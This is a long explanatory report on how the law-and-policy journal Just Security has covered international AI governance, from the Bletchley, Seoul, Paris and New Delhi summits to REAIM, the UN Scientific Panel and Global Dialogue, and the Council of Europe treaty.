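# Just Security's coverage of international AI governance summits and treaties

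## What Just Security is and what it has published on international AI governance

Just Security is an online journal of law and policy based at New York University School of Law. It publishes daily on national security, democracy, the rule of law and rights. Its archive on artificial intelligence goes back to 2020. Since 2023, when governments started holding summits on AI, it has covered efforts to govern the technology internationally through these summits, the United Nations process, a Council of Europe treaty and several proposals for new international institutions.

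Ryan Goodman, a law professor at NYU, and Steve Vladeck, then at American University, launched the site on 23 September 2013 to cover US national security law. The announcement, NYU Law's *New blog Just Security to launch, led by Ryan Goodman*, named government officials, legislators, foreign policy experts and journalists as the main audience. Much of the early coverage was about drone strikes and the "war on terror". Orey's profile of the site, *Broadening the Conversation* (2022), describes how coverage later extended to the war in Ukraine and threats to American democracy. The site moved into the law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security in 2018, and Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, joined Goodman as co-editor-in-chief in 2020. Orey is the law school's public affairs director, so the profile is friendly. In a remark relevant to AI diplomacy,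 Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then a UN special rapporteur, told Orey that ambassadors and their experts read the site and that it influences them.

Just Security publishes articles by outside contributors as well as by people on its masthead. It describes its authors as people with significant government experience, academics, civil society practitioners and people directly affected by national security policies. Contributors submit full drafts, and Just Security asks them to confirm that no other outlet has the piece. Articles carry their authors' names, and according to the *About Us* page, the views are the authors' own, expressed in a personal capacity, and not those of any editor, funder or employer. The same page describes the journal as editorially independent and non-partisan, and thanks Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Open Society Foundations, Atlantic Philanthropies, two parts of NYU and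 individual donors for their support.

That notice matters for AI coverage because Just Security's contributors contradict each other on basic points. In November 2024, Keegan McBride and Dean Ball published "The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race". Martin and Kelly (2026), in "A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)", argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Positions on the AI race therefore need to be attributed to individual authors rather than to Just Security.

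### The 2023 symposium and the AI initiative

Just Security's coverage of AI governance became more organized with a symposium, "AI Governance: Power, Justice, and the Limits of the Law", which opened on 18 October 2023, shortly before the first government AI summit. Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security who had worked at the White House National Security Council, wrote the opening essay, *Introduction to Symposium*.

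Rosen builds the essay around "AI power", meaning the potential of AI to shape people's prospects, options and attitudes. AI tools let fewer individuals shape the choices of many more people. Governments already use them to watch dissidents and allocate scarce resources, and companies use them to decide which goods and content consumers see. Only a small group of countries and corporations controls the infrastructure, hardware and data that advanced models need, and Rosen adds that the same actors dominate the debate about how to govern AI. This raises four sets of questions. Who benefits from AI power, and what rights do they have? How does it create or change rights and duties? Who has the proper authority to exercise it, and under what conditions? What institutions, policies and laws would keep its exercise legitimate and accountable?

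The symposium's stated purpose was for technologists, political scientists, legal scholars and ethicists to recommend ways to reduce the harms of AI and share its rewards justly. Rosen cited recent proposals in the United States, the United Kingdom and the G7 as the reason to hold the debate then. The question about authority bears most directly on international governance. If the states that own the computing power also write the rules, the choice of whom to invite to a summit affects its legitimacy.

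The introduction lists six instalments and promises more each week. The six in fact came out over eleven weeks:

- Simon Chesterman, "The Tragedy of AI Governance" (18 October 2023)
- Gavin Wilde, on signalling and perception between states in the era of AI (20 October)
- John Zerilli, on process rights when public services become automated (26 October)
- Arthur Holland Michel, on whether AI is the right weapon for democracies (13 November)
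- Talita de Souza Dias and Rashmin Sagoo, on international law as a starting point for AI governance (2 January 2024)
- Kayla Blomquist and Keegan McBride, on what global leadership in AI means (4 January)

The pieces by Chesterman and by Dias and Sagoo deal most directly with international governance. The others cover military signalling, domestic administration and competition between states, so the project was about AI and power, with diplomacy as one part of it.

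Just Security later added a standing programme, which Bridgeman and Goodman (2025) launched on 6 January 2025 in *Announcing Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*, with Rosen as its first director. The initiative was to analyse how new technology affects security, democracy, foreign policy and rights, and to bring technologists and policymakers into conversation. It would begin with a speaker series in partnership with the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

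According to Just Security's announcement, Rosen had advised the US and UK governments on global AI governance, taken part in expert meetings for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and represented Just Security at a summit on military AI in South Korea. This involvement gave the coverage access, but it also meant that one person was at times a participant in the process, the head of the programme covering it and the podcast guest explaining it. That overlap matters when the coverage assesses whether these meetings achieve anything.

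Rosen no longer directs the initiative. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's staff page, *Brianna Rosen*, lists Rosen as the institute's research director for frontier security and a former director of the initiative. Just Security's own *Brianna Rosen* page lists Rosen as an executive editor. It is unclear who runs the initiative now. Just Security's *Masthead* in September 2026 lists a junior fellow for emerging tech and AI but no director of the initiative. The tag page, Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*, holds 26 articles, a small share of what the site has published on AI.

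### The events, and what Just Security published on them

International diplomacy on AI consists of several separate processes. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Another series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), deals only with military uses and held its second meeting in Seoul four months after the AI summit there. At the United Nations, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, reported in December 2023 and September 2024. UN members also agreed the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, promising a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced a treaty, the Framework Convention.

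A binding instrument creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, while a non-binding one records political commitments, and a state that ignores them faces at most political consequences. The Framework Convention is the binding instrument among these processes. *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), dates its adoption to 17 May 2024 and notes that countries outside Europe may join. The official text, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is dated 5 September 2024, when signing began in Vilnius.

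A state that signs the treaty is bound by its duties only after ratifying it and once the treaty has entered into force. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, counted eleven Council of Europe members, the EU and the United States among the signatories of the convention, which was not yet in force.

The New Delhi summit declaration, by contrast, is non-binding. The United States endorsed it, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) treats the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal structures for governing AI globally. These positions are compatible because the declaration contains no commitments a court could enforce.

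Just Security has covered these processes very unevenly. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury wrote ahead of the second and third REAIM summits, and Zena Assaad wrote about AI hype after the third. Rosen and Bridgeman chaired and spoke at sessions of the second, according to that week's Just Security podcast, and then wrote about it together. On the UN, Clara Apt summarised what leaders said about AI at the 2024 General Assembly. *At the U.N. General Assembly, Competition May Outdo Cooperation* (Gowan, Forti and Sekijima, 2026) previewed the 2026 session, and Forti and Sekijima returned afterwards for a podcast, *What Happened at the 2026 UN General Assembly?* (Forti, Sekijima and Gienger, 2026). Both 2026 items cover the Assembly as a whole, where AI was one subject alongside wars and budget shortfalls, though The Jerusalem Post's *Takeaways from a week of UNGA speeches, meetings, hallway diplomacy*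 also highlighted the leaders' debate on AI.

The table lists the main events and the pieces whose titles or stated subjects match them. "No title" means that no title in the journal's AI archive names the event.

| Date | Event | Just Security pieces |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI summit, Bletchley Park | No title |
| December 2023 | Advisory Body's first report | No title |
| May 2024 | AI summit, Seoul | No title |
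| 5 September 2024 | Framework Convention opens for signature | No title |
| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | Vestner and Cleobury, 5 September; podcast with Rosen, 12 September; Rosen and Bridgeman, 26 September |
| September 2024 | UN General Assembly, with the Advisory Body's final report and the Global Digital Compact | Apt, 1 October, on the Assembly; no title on the report or the Compact |
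| February 2025 | AI summit, Paris | Podcast with Rosen, 12 February |
| August 2025 | General Assembly sets up the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No title |
| Early 2026 | Third REAIM summit | Vestner and Cleobury, 2 February; Assaad, 6 March |
| 16–21 February 2026 | AI summit, New Delhi | No title |
| September 2026 | UN General Assembly | Gowan and colleagues, 17 September; podcast by Forti and colleagues, 2 October |

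REAIM appears in four archive titles and the AI summit series in one. Much of that is probably because the journal has its origins in the law of war and counterterrorism, and because its editors attended the 2024 REAIM summit. The podcast on the Paris summit came out five weeks after the AI initiative began. By the following spring, Rosen had moved to IAPS, which published its own analysis, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

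### What the archive leaves out

Just Security's AI archive held 187 entries on 29 November 2026. Eighteen date from before 2023, 23 from 2023, 32 from 2024, 38 from 2025 and 76, about two-fifths of the total, from 2026. Most entries concern American policy, export controls, surveillance or the use of AI in war. No title mentions the Bletchley summit, the May 2024 Seoul summit, New Delhi, the Advisory Body, the Framework Convention or the Global Digital Compact.

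Authors discuss some of these events in broader pieces. The February 2024 Just Security podcast with Robert Trager, a scholar of AI governance, opens by mentioning the British summit as part of a "flurry of efforts to regulate AI", between an American executive order and a European Union deal. A search by title would not find this episode.

The archive also lists only a selection of Just Security's articles on AI. On 22 November 2026, the site's tag page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, showed 396 articles, more than twice the archive's 187. The tag is applied loosely, though, and includes a piece on online mobilisation in Brazilian politics. Another filter on the site, under *AI & Emerging Technology*, gave 206 articles on AI in autumn 2026, much closer to the archive's figure. The gap between 187 and 396 therefore overstates how much serious writing on AI the archive omits.

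For autumn 2024, the Just Security tag listing confirms what the archive suggests. Twelve consecutive entries start with a book review and run through early September to 8 November 2024. The Framework Convention opened for signature and the Advisory Body delivered its final report in those weeks, but no title mentions either. The archive is close to complete for this period, as it contains every entry except the book review. The evidence on Bletchley and the May 2024 Seoul summit is weaker, because a title naming either could still be among the two hundred or so tagged articles that the archive leaves out.

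The archive misdates the Paris podcast to 12 February 2024, a year before the summit took place. Just Security's episode listing, *Key Takeaways from the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), gives 12 February 2025, and the archive places the episode between other items from February 2025, so the error looks like a typo. Sorting the entries by their printed dates would put the Paris episode next to the Trager interview.

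The omissions from late 2026 matter more, because proposals for international rules became much more frequent then. The archive includes *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), in which one of the journal's founding editors and a co-author call for urgent international legal efforts. It also includes *The AI Governance Momentum* (Owono, 2026), which sets out the aims of a series on who should answer for harm from AI. But it lacks the podcast on the 2026 General Assembly, although it lists several pieces published later that October, so a delay in updating cannot explain the omission. It also lacks both parts of Martin and Kelly's argument from mid-November. The second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.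 Delay is a likelier cause here, since the newest entry in the archive dates from 2 November. The latest contribution, *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture* (Karoum, 2026), appeared on 3 December and sets out a seven-step plan for governing frontier AI.

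## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Each of the four AI summits ended with a non-binding declaration. Governments focused mainly on the dangers of the most advanced models at Bletchley Park, but by New Delhi they focused mainly on spreading AI through their economies. More governments signed as the focus shifted, though the first and last were the only main texts that both the United States and China signed.

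| Summit | Main text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed |
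| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence) could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify the risks together and to develop their own policies in response, accepting that these might differ by country. They also backed an international report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

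Three months later, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said on Just Security's podcast that the summit had made the security risks of advanced AI, which only some people had worried about before, a normal thing for governments to discuss. He thought governments had also reached a sort of agreement on the need for global rules, but had said very little about what the rules should be or what international machinery would apply them.

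The declaration contains no commitment to global rules, and its language about national circumstances lets each government choose its own approach. The signatories mainly shared a description of the problem. Speaking of AI governance more broadly, Trager said that governments agreed to an extraordinary degree on principles but had not yet reached the decisions that would divide them. Trager compared this to climate change, where moving from "we need to do something" to deciding what to do proved very hard. One division was already visible in early 2024, as some states wanted to work through the United Nations while others preferred smaller groups that included them and left others out.

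Rosen, co-hosting, asked what to expect from "summit after summit after summit". Trager replied that if negotiators fall short at one meeting, they can hope to do better at the next, which in early 2024 was only months away. He added that this also takes pressure off political leaders, who can leave a hard decision to the next host. He still thought the series was worth having because it brought together people who would probably not meet elsewhere.

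Trager thought the hardest task for the next summits was to settle the content of global rules, and expected the Korean and French hosts to be nervous about it. An easier task was to update Bengio's report, so that governments had a scientific consensus to work from, much as they have on climate. Another was to check on companies' responsible scaling policies, which set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the developer would then apply. Several companies had presented such policies around the Bletchley summit, and Trager wanted to know whether they had since created procedures to carry them out, defined the vaguer terms and specified when extra protection was needed. The policies differed between companies, and Trager suspected that people within a single company would disagree about which risks counted as severe.

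Governments completed the science report, which was the easier task because it makes no policy recommendations and accepting it requires little of them. Bengio's team published an interim version days before the Seoul summit and the first full report in January 2025, shortly before Paris. By the 2026 edition, over 100 experts from more than 30 countries were contributing, according to Cyrus Hodes in Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026).

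Checks on companies went further at Seoul than Trager had asked, but then stalled. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders called for safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and they separately agreed to build a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments gave companies a common template and a deadline for what had been a loose practice.

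The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the run-up to the Paris summit, but other signatories missed it. The statement that governments issued in Paris notes the earlier voluntary commitments but does not assess whether companies had kept them. It also contains no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers from 27 countries and the EU had announced in Seoul that they aimed to develop proposals on them before the French summit.

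One host passed a hard question to the next, who dropped it, which is close to what Trager had feared. But a change of government in Washington probably mattered more than how often the summits were held. Nine months separated Seoul from Paris, and a year separated Paris from New Delhi. If frequent meetings had made it easier for governments to put off commitments, the longer gaps should have brought firmer results, but the results became vaguer.

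### Paris

*The AI Presidency* (Rosen, 2024), published in Just Security on 16 December 2024, examined the likely consequences of Donald Trump's return to office five weeks later. Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Rosen expected change to be "more evolutionary than revolutionary" because federal agencies had developed their own rules and procedures under more than one administration, partly on the basis of Trump's own orders of 2019 and 2020. Rosen expected companies to get more freedom to regulate themselves, and the remaining regulation to target particular uses of AI rather than its development.

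Rosen expected the new administration to take a harder line on China, with wider export controls and fewer loopholes in the existing ones. The Paris summit would be a "litmus test" of whether it would also pursue limited cooperation with China on AI governance. If the United States withdrew, Europe might have to lead, though from a weak position, because the EU and Britain had attracted $9.5 billion of AI investment in the previous year, against about $66 billion in the United States. Rosen warned that "America First" could end as "America Alone", and thought China stood to gain most from a split between America and Europe because it was already promoting its own vision of AI governance at the UN and paying for digital infrastructure in poorer countries.

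In Paris, governments including China and India signed a statement committing them to widen access to AI, avoid concentration in the AI market, and attend to AI's effects on work and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

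China signed the statement and the United States did not, so taken literally, the litmus test came out negative. But it was a poor test, because the statement did not commit the two countries to do anything together and the American objection was not mainly about China's signature. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing" about safety. An administration with that view could have refused to sign the same text even if China had not attended.

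In Just Security's podcast on the Paris summit, Rosen said that Europe, and France in particular, was trying a more pro-innovation approach. It would loosen some regulation and focus on getting AI adopted, while still asking for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. Rosen doubted that this would bring much influence, because most of the capital and infrastructure was in the United States, and Britain would probably follow the American lead.

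The second takeaway was that everyone had embraced open source, meaning models that developers release for others to run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released an open model that rivalled leading American systems, and participants in Paris wanted open tools that would promote safety and reflect democratic values. Rosen had gone in a single day from a forum on protecting advanced models against theft to an evening with open-source advocates, and found the contrast jarring. Rosen concluded that governments need both open tools for online safety and well-guarded closed systems where national security depends on them. That is reasonable, but it leaves open which models belong in which group, which is what most of the dispute is about.

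The third takeaway was that "AI security" was becoming the new "AI safety". Safety had become a partisan word in Washington, while security still had support from both parties. Rosen welcomed the attention to security but pointed out that the two are very different, since protecting a model from theft does not make its behaviour safe.

This last observation was the first to prove right. Two days after the podcast appeared, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name when it turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

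The American renaming is also relevant to Rosen's December forecast. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, as promised. Rosen had reported British worries that the new team might scrap the safety institute altogether, but it survived with a narrower emphasis on national security and voluntary agreements with developers. "Evolutionary" is therefore a fair description of what happened to the institute, but a poor one of American diplomacy, given the refusal in Paris three weeks after the inauguration.

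Rosen's forecast about China was the least accurate. Washington and Beijing escalated their technology restrictions during 2025 but then negotiated to roll them back. In Just Security's *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026* (2026), Geoffrey Gertz, a former White House economic official, described a "fragile détente", with the administration effectively pausing new competitive measures against China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noted in the same collection that Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. A year into Trump's term, the controls that Rosen had expected to tighten had become bargaining chips. Gertz expected the truce to break down eventually, so Rosen may only have been early.

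Rosen found the treatment of the Global South the saddest part of the Paris summit. Colleagues from government and civil society, and former UN staff, felt that poorer countries had been left behind and that nobody still wanted a truly inclusive framework. This impression came from conversations, and some facts weigh against it. India co-chaired the summit, and participation had grown from 28 states at Bletchley Park to more than 100, according to ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). But attending a summit does not give a country influence over how AI is developed, and the next summit was a better test of Rosen's concern.

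### New Delhi

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. Its declaration, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade has published in full, covers access to computing and other AI resources, economic growth, trustworthy AI, science, skills and energy efficiency. Most of its concrete items are new voluntary schemes, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy systems. Governments mostly "take note" of these schemes, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising to join.

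The text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk." IAPS also observed that the declaration omits frontier AI, even though company executives at the summit were talking about the near arrival of AI with general, human-level abilities. The companies' voluntary commitments there focused much less on severe risks than the ones they had made in Seoul. Little more than two years after Bletchley Park, the official documents no longer covered that summit's original subject.

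The declaration contained so little to object to that it drew 88 endorsements by 21 February and then three more, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The signatories included the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Iran and Israel. The United States signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported. Judged by Rosen's "litmus test" a year earlier, a joint signature from Washington and Beijing would have looked like a breakthrough, but in New Delhi it showed only that both could accept a text that imposed no obligations on them.

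The Global South fared better on the agenda in New Delhi than in Paris. Affordable access to AI is the first topic after the declaration's preamble, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week with major investment but fewer binding commitments. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* judged that, despite its location, the summit continued Paris's shift from governance and safety toward innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. It warned that governments do not gain real autonomy by building critical infrastructure on proprietary systems they cannot audit. Rosen was concerned about poorer countries having a voice in making the rules, and the summit offered them little of that because it made hardly any rules.

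Just Security published no article devoted to the summit, as far as its AI archive shows. The closest it came was one section of Hodes's piece of 10 March 2026. The piece is mainly about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, which in December 2025 began producing thousands of sexualised images of real people per hour without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. Hodes wanted national AI safety institutes to commit to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses borders, and thought their existing network, built up through the four summits, was the natural body to bring them together.

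The proposal addresses a real gap, since no regulator could act on Grok outside its own territory. Yet it depends on the summits' network of institutes, which the New Delhi Declaration does not mention and whose American member no longer has "safety" in its name. Hodes does not explain why governments that agreed only to take note of a voluntary toolkit in February would accept binding deadlines for sharing incident data.

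A second Just Security article, *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, addressed a major theme of the New Delhi summit without mentioning the summit. In the article, published on 5 March, Kian Vesteinsson and Grant Baker of Freedom House warned that state investment in domestic AI could strengthen censorship and surveillance, especially under authoritarian governments. India, France and the United States had each given sovereignty a different meaning in New Delhi. The article's argument applies directly to the summit's declaration, which expresses respect for "national sovereignty" but does not mention human rights. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

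### The military summits

Just Security followed the separate REAIM series much more closely. The second REAIM summit was held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2024), a preview, reported that 35 countries, including China, had already agreed on the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. In the end, 61 countries endorsed it, but China did not, which Vestner and Cleobury later attributed mainly to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

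Rosen was disappointed, calling the Blueprint's principles "quite banal" in Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024). But Chinese representatives had privately voiced concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, and Rosen took this as a sign that states can share a worry without agreeing on a text. Rosen wanted states to publish their military AI policies and work out how existing law applies to particular uses. Rosen and Bridgeman's *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI* (2024) only introduces videos of their panels. Rosen's *From Principles to Action* (2024), for the Carnegie Council, gives a fuller written account, including Bridgeman's argument that transparency builds trust and so can speed up adoption.

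Before the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, Vestner and Cleobury warned that the United States, which had helped drive the first two, would no longer lead. Zena Assaad's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) reported that only 39 states endorsed the outcome, and that neither the United States nor China was among them. Assaad praised the text's concrete measures, including those on testing and procurement, and criticised a "fabricated" fear of falling behind that was pushing militaries to buy AI too fast.

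Assaad also linked the missing endorsements to the more specific text. This explanation is plausible, but China had already refused to endorse the vaguer 2024 document, and American policy had changed with the administration. A commentary from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS, 2026) adds that the summit took place later than planned and that states had lost momentum in the meantime.

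Kenya has offered to host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, though some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) suggests that the Nairobi summit should give countries in the Global South better access to the people developing the technology. The paper also notes that Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

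## The United Nations process and the Council of Europe treaty

The AI summits' declarations impose no legal duties. Governments that want binding rules for AI can use existing international law or write a new treaty. At the UN, they have so far agreed only to a scientific panel and an annual discussion. The Council of Europe wrote a treaty, but by October 2026 it had only one of the five ratifications it needs to take effect.

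### Existing law or a new treaty

In *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, published by Just Security in January 2024, Talita de Souza Dias and Rashmin Sagoo argued that AI governance should start with existing law. They reason that international law is technology-neutral. Most of its rules concern conduct, such as attacking another state, so a state that breaks a rule with the help of AI has still broken it. They cite the International Court of Justice, which has affirmed that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to all weapons.

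Dias and Sagoo think most existing rules are general enough for lawyers to extend to AI through what they call "evolutionary interpretation", though some concern a single technology, such as radio broadcasting. They therefore consider a treaty on AI "not a given". In their view, states should first work out how existing law applies to AI, and then ask whether it leaves gaps, for instance in protecting vulnerable people. Treaties take a lot of time and political will, and technology may overtake them. States might also weaken existing standards to reach a consensus, which could leave people less protected than before.

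Dias and Sagoo take as their model the work on cyber operations, where UN working groups, academic manuals and published national positions have clarified how older rules apply. They call this significant progress, but it is a mixed precedent. Governments broadly agree that international law applies in cyberspace but still disagree about some of its basic rules. Britain, for example, denies that a cyber operation can be unlawful merely because it violates another state's sovereignty.

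One of their examples, interference in a foreign election, shows how far existing law reaches. The principle of non-intervention forbids states to meddle in each other's affairs, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that coercion is the essence of unlawful intervention. If a government used AI to break into another country's electoral roll and delete voters, few lawyers would hesitate to call that coercion. Lawyers disagree about whether flooding social media with fabricated videos of a candidate is also coercion, because people deceived by the videos still vote as they choose.

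AI makes the fake videos much cheaper to produce, but the law was uncertain before AI. Dias and Sagoo could fairly reply that they want states to find this kind of gap. To close it, states would still have to agree on what coercion means, and some of the states whose agreement matters most run such operations themselves. The politics that make a treaty difficult would also make that agreement difficult.

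In October 2025, Dias, by then writing for the non-profit Partnership on AI, applied the argument to AI agents, which can act without continuous human oversight. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* again puts existing law first, but is more open about its limits. A state is normally responsible only for conduct that the law attributes to it, and usually only for harm it could have foreseen, but an agent may belong to a private company and behave in ways nobody predicted. Companies' human rights commitments are voluntary, and the UN Security Council is often too divided to enforce anything.

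Dias states the attribution problem too broadly, writing that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. If an intelligence service deploys an agent to disrupt a foreign election, its government is as responsible as it would be for any other tool. The problem does arise when a private firm's agent spreads false claims about a foreign vote without instructions from any government. The firm's home state might then be liable for failing to take reasonable care, but Dias says only that international law "arguably" imposes such a duty.

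In 2025, Dias described international accountability for the harm that agents cause as "not a given", the same phrase used about the treaty in 2024. That concession strengthens the case for new binding rules, but Dias does not draw this conclusion. The article asks governments and companies to test agents, limit what they can do and provide remedies. It also asks the UN to appoint a Special Rapporteur on AI and human rights to clarify how existing law applies. A rapporteur could make the law easier to follow, but states could still reject the rapporteur's interpretation.

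### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN process began with an Advisory Body. On Just Security's podcast in February 2024, Robert Trager said that the body's interim report defines the functions of international AI governance but "hasn't converged on mechanisms" for carrying them out.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The report bases much of its argument on representation. The Advisory Body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the negotiations on the Council of Europe treaty. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. The Advisory Body also agrees with Dias and Sagoo that international law, especially human rights law, already applies to AI.

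According to the summary in the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the seven recommendations were:

- an international scientific panel
- a regular policy dialogue
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build skills and share computing power
- a global fund
- a framework for data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

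These were the kind of mechanisms Trager had found missing, but none would give the UN authority over a state or a company.

Three days later, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Clara Apt explained both in Just Security's *AI at UNGA79* on 1 October. One of the Compact's five objectives is to improve international governance of AI, and Apt summarizes its main paragraphs. States commit to equitable and inclusive approaches to AI and to reducing its risks in line with international law (paragraph 52). They agree to help developing countries build their own capacity and to address harm to workers and the environment (paragraph 53). They will also assess where AI is heading, share good practice and promote human oversight (paragraph 55).

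The most concrete promise is in paragraph 56, where states commit to creating the Scientific Panel and starting the Global Dialogue. Paragraph 57 leaves the terms of both to later negotiations, led by one developed and one developing country. In paragraph 63, states ask the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding to help countries build AI capacity. Elsewhere in the Compact, they call on technology companies to build safeguards into the training of models and to label AI-generated content.

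Apt also reported what leaders said about AI that week. Secretary-General António Guterres called AI one of two existential threats, alongside climate change, and President Biden said there might be "no greater test of our leadership". Most of the other speeches Apt groups under existential threats were about disinformation and trust in elections, so the heading makes leaders sound more worried about catastrophe than they were. Brazil's President Lula criticised an "oligopoly of knowledge" in the Global North, and Malawi's President Chakwera complained that AI was giving some nations unfair advantages. The leaders of Vietnam, Portugal and Mauritius wanted rules anchored in international law. Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis observed that AI had no equivalent of the annual climate conferences.

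The recap explains the Compact usefully but covers the disagreements behind it poorly. Apt quotes no Chinese official and does not ask which governments opposed a stronger UN role, although Trager had mentioned their resistance on the same site eight months earlier.

The UN General Assembly took eleven more months to agree on terms for the two bodies. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August, limits both to non-military AI. It gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

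The Assembly's terms were more modest than the Advisory Body's proposals:

| Advisory Body's proposal | What the General Assembly agreed |
|---|---|
| Panel to publish an annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs if the Panel wants them |
| Dialogue twice a year, with voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | Dialogue once a year, for up to two days, with no mention of incidents |
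| Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options |
| AI office to support the new bodies | Support from the Secretariat within existing resources |

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. This shows little about how much governments want from the two bodies, though it made them look uncontroversial. Only six months later, in New Delhi, the United States rejected global governance.

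Guterres launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the same week the Security Council was due to debate AI, as PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) reported. In February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, he announced that the 40 experts had been confirmed, according to Digital Watch (2026). The UN scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, according to UNU-CPR's *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

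The Panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report shortly before that meeting. Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. He also leads the summits' science report, so the two projects overlap. The UN Panel has a broader remit, which includes the benefits of AI, and its members come from a pool that the whole Assembly has approved. That should make its findings harder for countries outside the summits' inner circle to dismiss as the work of others.

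The Dialogue's value also lies mainly in its membership, since every UN member can take part. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* argues that frameworks from the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe apply only to small groups of states, while people in the Global South are among those most exposed to harm from AI. The Dialogue's stated aims in the resolution are to help meet the UN's development goals and close digital divides, which fits the complaints from Brazil and Malawi that Apt had reported.

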